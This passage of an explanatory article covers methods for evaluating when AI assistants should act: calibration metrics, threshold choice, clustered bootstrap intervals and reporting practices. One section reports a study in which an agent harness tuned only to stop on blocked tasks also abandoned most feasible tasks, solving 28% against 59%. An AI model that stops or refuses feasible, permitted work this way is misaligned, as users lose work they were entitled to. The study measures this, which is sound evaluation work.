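A large spread in the best threshold may also matter less than it seems. For the tuned text network and the two yes-or-no language models, 94% to 98% of scores are below 0.05 or at least 0.95. Any threshold between those two values leads to almost the same actions, so the best one can vary with little effect on the results.

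These thresholds were chosen using the test labels, which is acceptable for diagnosis but not for claims about performance. The main results avoid this problem because the developers fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every language model.

### What the trigger still achieved

The trigger was useful despite its poor probabilities. The full system, in which the graph model also supplies a list of relevant files and pages, raised F1 by an average of 16.7 percentage points over the language models alone. Most of that gain came from other parts of the system. When Liu and colleagues kept the list and the prompt but called the language model at every event, F1 fell by 3.2 points on average. Replacing the list with random entries lowered F1 by 8.6 points.

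The trigger improved the scores of all 14 language models by 2.2 to 5.3 points. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would provide, because the trigger made the same decisions on the same 233 events each time.

Liu and colleagues also used the trigger to filter the output of two existing assistants from the original benchmark. F1 rose by 1.4 points for one and 0.9 for the other, and calls to the language model fell by 25% and 21%. The trigger takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 and 79 for the two yes-or-no language models and almost four seconds for the one that writes suggestions. Because the trigger runs after every event, its low latency makes even a modest improvement in deciding when to act worthwhile.

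However, the trigger is not selective. It fires on about 81% of all events, including 59% of those that mention no recognisable file, application or other entity and 92% of the rest. Only 34% of events are positive on the label used for the Brier score, so at least 47% of all events are false positives, which makes the false positive rate at least 71%. On the most generous label, 86% of events are positive, and acting on 81% looks reasonable. An evaluator has to decide which label matches what users want before concluding that the trigger fires too often.

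F1 also stays fairly high for systems that act too often when positive cases are common. One of the two existing assistants had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66%. These figures come from a model used as a judge. Lu and colleagues found that its labels matched people's on every needless offer in its test, but on only 80% of the cases where a user needed help and the system stayed silent. The downstream scores may therefore understate the harm from missed chances to help.

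### Different subsets and balanced test sets

A second evaluation that uses all three metrics concerns the decision to stop working. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents pairs of tasks, one feasible and one blocked. A blocked task might ask for eleven lost records when only five ever existed. The agents stated a probability that the task could be completed, and separately either did the work or stopped and explained the problem.

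The researchers kept the language model fixed and searched for better harnesses, meaning the prompts and control code around it. One search rewarded only correct stopping on blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded completing feasible ones. On new customer-service tasks, the results were:

| Harness | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Skill score | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.631 | 0.318 | 0.308 | −0.27 | 59% |
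| Selected for stopping | 0.858 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.09 | 28% |
| Selected for both | 0.825 | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.07 | 59% |

The two selected harnesses are practically indistinguishable by AUC, Brier score and ECE, and the intervals for all three differences include zero. Yet one solved twice as many feasible tasks as the other. The metrics measured the agents' stated beliefs, which were about equally good, but not how the agents acted on them.

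The skill scores use a reference of 0.25 because the test set contains 32 blocked and 32 feasible tasks. Chen and colleagues state that this split is not an estimate of how often blocked tasks occur in practice. If 5% of real tasks were blocked, always predicting a 95% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.0475, which is a much harder reference to beat. Precision would also fall, from 80% to 17%, for an agent that stops on 80% of blocked tasks and 20% of feasible ones.

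On a benchmark of command-line tasks, AUC is computed on 71 tasks for the initial harness and 75 for the selected one, while the Brier score and ECE are computed on the 46 tasks common to both. From the initial harness to the selected one, AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.880 and the Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.149. These changes do not establish that ranking got slightly worse or that calibration improved, because the two AUCs cover different tasks and the intervals for the changes in Brier score and ECE include zero. Interpreting the Brier score also requires knowing the share of feasible tasks among the 46. If the share is 50%, a score of 0.186 beats the reference of 0.25, but if it is 80%, the reference is 0.16 and the same score has negative skill.

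The study also shows how selecting a system on the same cases used to report its performance can inflate the results. In customer service, choosing the best of many harnesses raised the rate of correct stopping from 42% to 61% on the 64 blocked tasks used for the search. On 32 new blocked tasks, the rate was 25% both before and after the search. Choosing a threshold on test data inflates results for the same reason, but usually by less because developers adjust only one number.

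### Events from the same session

The 233 events in the desktop test set come from only 12 scenarios, so they carry less information than 233 unrelated events would.

Hanley and McNeil's formula, which treats all events as independent, gives the graph model's AUC of 0.738 a standard error of about 0.041. The approximate 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.82, which already includes the 0.668 of the best language-model trigger. (A comparison on the same events would be more precise than this overlap suggests.) To allow for dependence, survey statisticians use the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

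**design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),**

where m is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. With 233 / 12 = 19.4 events per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.84 and the interval widens to about 0.60 to 0.87. The formula is meant for averages, so this is only a rough guide for AUC.

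A clustered bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without assuming a value for ρ:

1. Draw sessions at random from the test set, with repetition, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include every event from each session drawn, and include it twice if the session came up twice.
3. Calculate AUC, the Brier score and ECE on the resulting set. To compare two triggers, calculate the difference between them on the same set.
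4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The *evalci* library (2026) resamples whole groups this way. Chen and colleagues did the same with their customer-service tasks, keeping each blocked task with its feasible counterpart.

The correction matters more for some datasets than for others. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the quality of their research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but didn't change the most common ranking. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that adjusting for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large.

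With 12 scenarios, even the corrected interval is likely to be too narrow. *GYROval* reports that standard errors adjusted for grouping are too small on average when there are fewer than about 50 groups. It also reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the standard intervals for small evaluations with grouped questions, and considers a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

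Recording more scenarios helps more than recording longer ones. If events in the same scenario have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 233 events give about as much information as 82 independent ones. Doubling the number of events in each scenario would raise that to 97, while doubling the number of scenarios would raise it to 164.

Repeating a test on the same events doesn't show how much the results would vary on new events. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.733 with a standard deviation of 0.009 across repeated runs of the same test. That is less than a quarter of the standard error for new events.

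### What an evaluation should report

Each item below would have prevented or exposed one of the problems above:

1. The label, who assigned it, and the base rate in the training, recalibration and test data. Any Brier score above 0.25 has negative skill, but without the 34% nobody could calculate how negative, or tell that the graph model would have positive skill after recalibration.
2. AUC, the Brier score and ECE on the same cases with the same label. The desktop study pairs an AUC of 0.738 with a Brier score that belongs to an AUC of 0.703, and the command-line results mix subsets of 71, 75 and 46 tasks.
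3. The Brier skill score, with constant predictions in the same table. A constant 0.5 beats the temperature-scaled graph model on both the Brier score and ECE.
4. A calibration plot that shows the direction of the errors. ECE alone ranks a verb lookup above the best trigger, and gives no hint that temperature scaling is the wrong correction for scores that are too high.
5. Precision and the Brier score at the expected real base rate, if the test set is artificially balanced like the 32 blocked and 32 feasible tasks.
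6. The threshold, the data used to choose it, and the share of opportunities at which the system acts. The 81% is easy to miss in the desktop study because it has to be worked out from two subgroups.
7. The number of sessions, and intervals from resampling whole sessions. A test set of 233 events sounds much larger than one of 12 scenarios.
8. Results with the trigger removed and everything else unchanged. Of the desktop system's gain of 16.7 points, the trigger accounts for about 3.2. If the costs of errors are known, net benefit should accompany this comparison.

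In their survey, Tang and colleagues make similar recommendations: report the base rate first, then precision, recall, either F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), and false interventions per hour. For systems that output probabilities, they add the Brier score, calibration curves and ECE with confidence intervals, and warn against ever using ECE as the only evidence of calibration. The desktop results support that warning. Items 2 and 3 make the advice more specific, because an evaluator could report every metric in the survey and still mix labels or overlook negative skill.

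In their survey, Tang and colleagues also recommend measuring timing, which the three metrics leave out. Suppose a user is stuck for two minutes, which spans eight checks at 15-second intervals, and the assistant offers help at three of them. Counted by check, recall is 3/8 and precision is 1. Tang and colleagues instead match each period of need with at most one offer. Recall is then 1, because the user got help in time, and precision is 1/3, because two of the offers were repeats. They also measure how early or late each matched offer came compared with the ideal moment.

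It also recommends a coverage-risk curve, which plots risk, the average loss among the system's actions, against coverage, the share of opportunities at which it acts. If a needless action counts as a loss of 1, trigger A has a risk of 0.47 when it acts on 2% of opportunities and 0.87 when it acts on 12%. A developer can use the curve to see how often the system can act before too many of its actions are needless, instead of relying on the result at a single best threshold.
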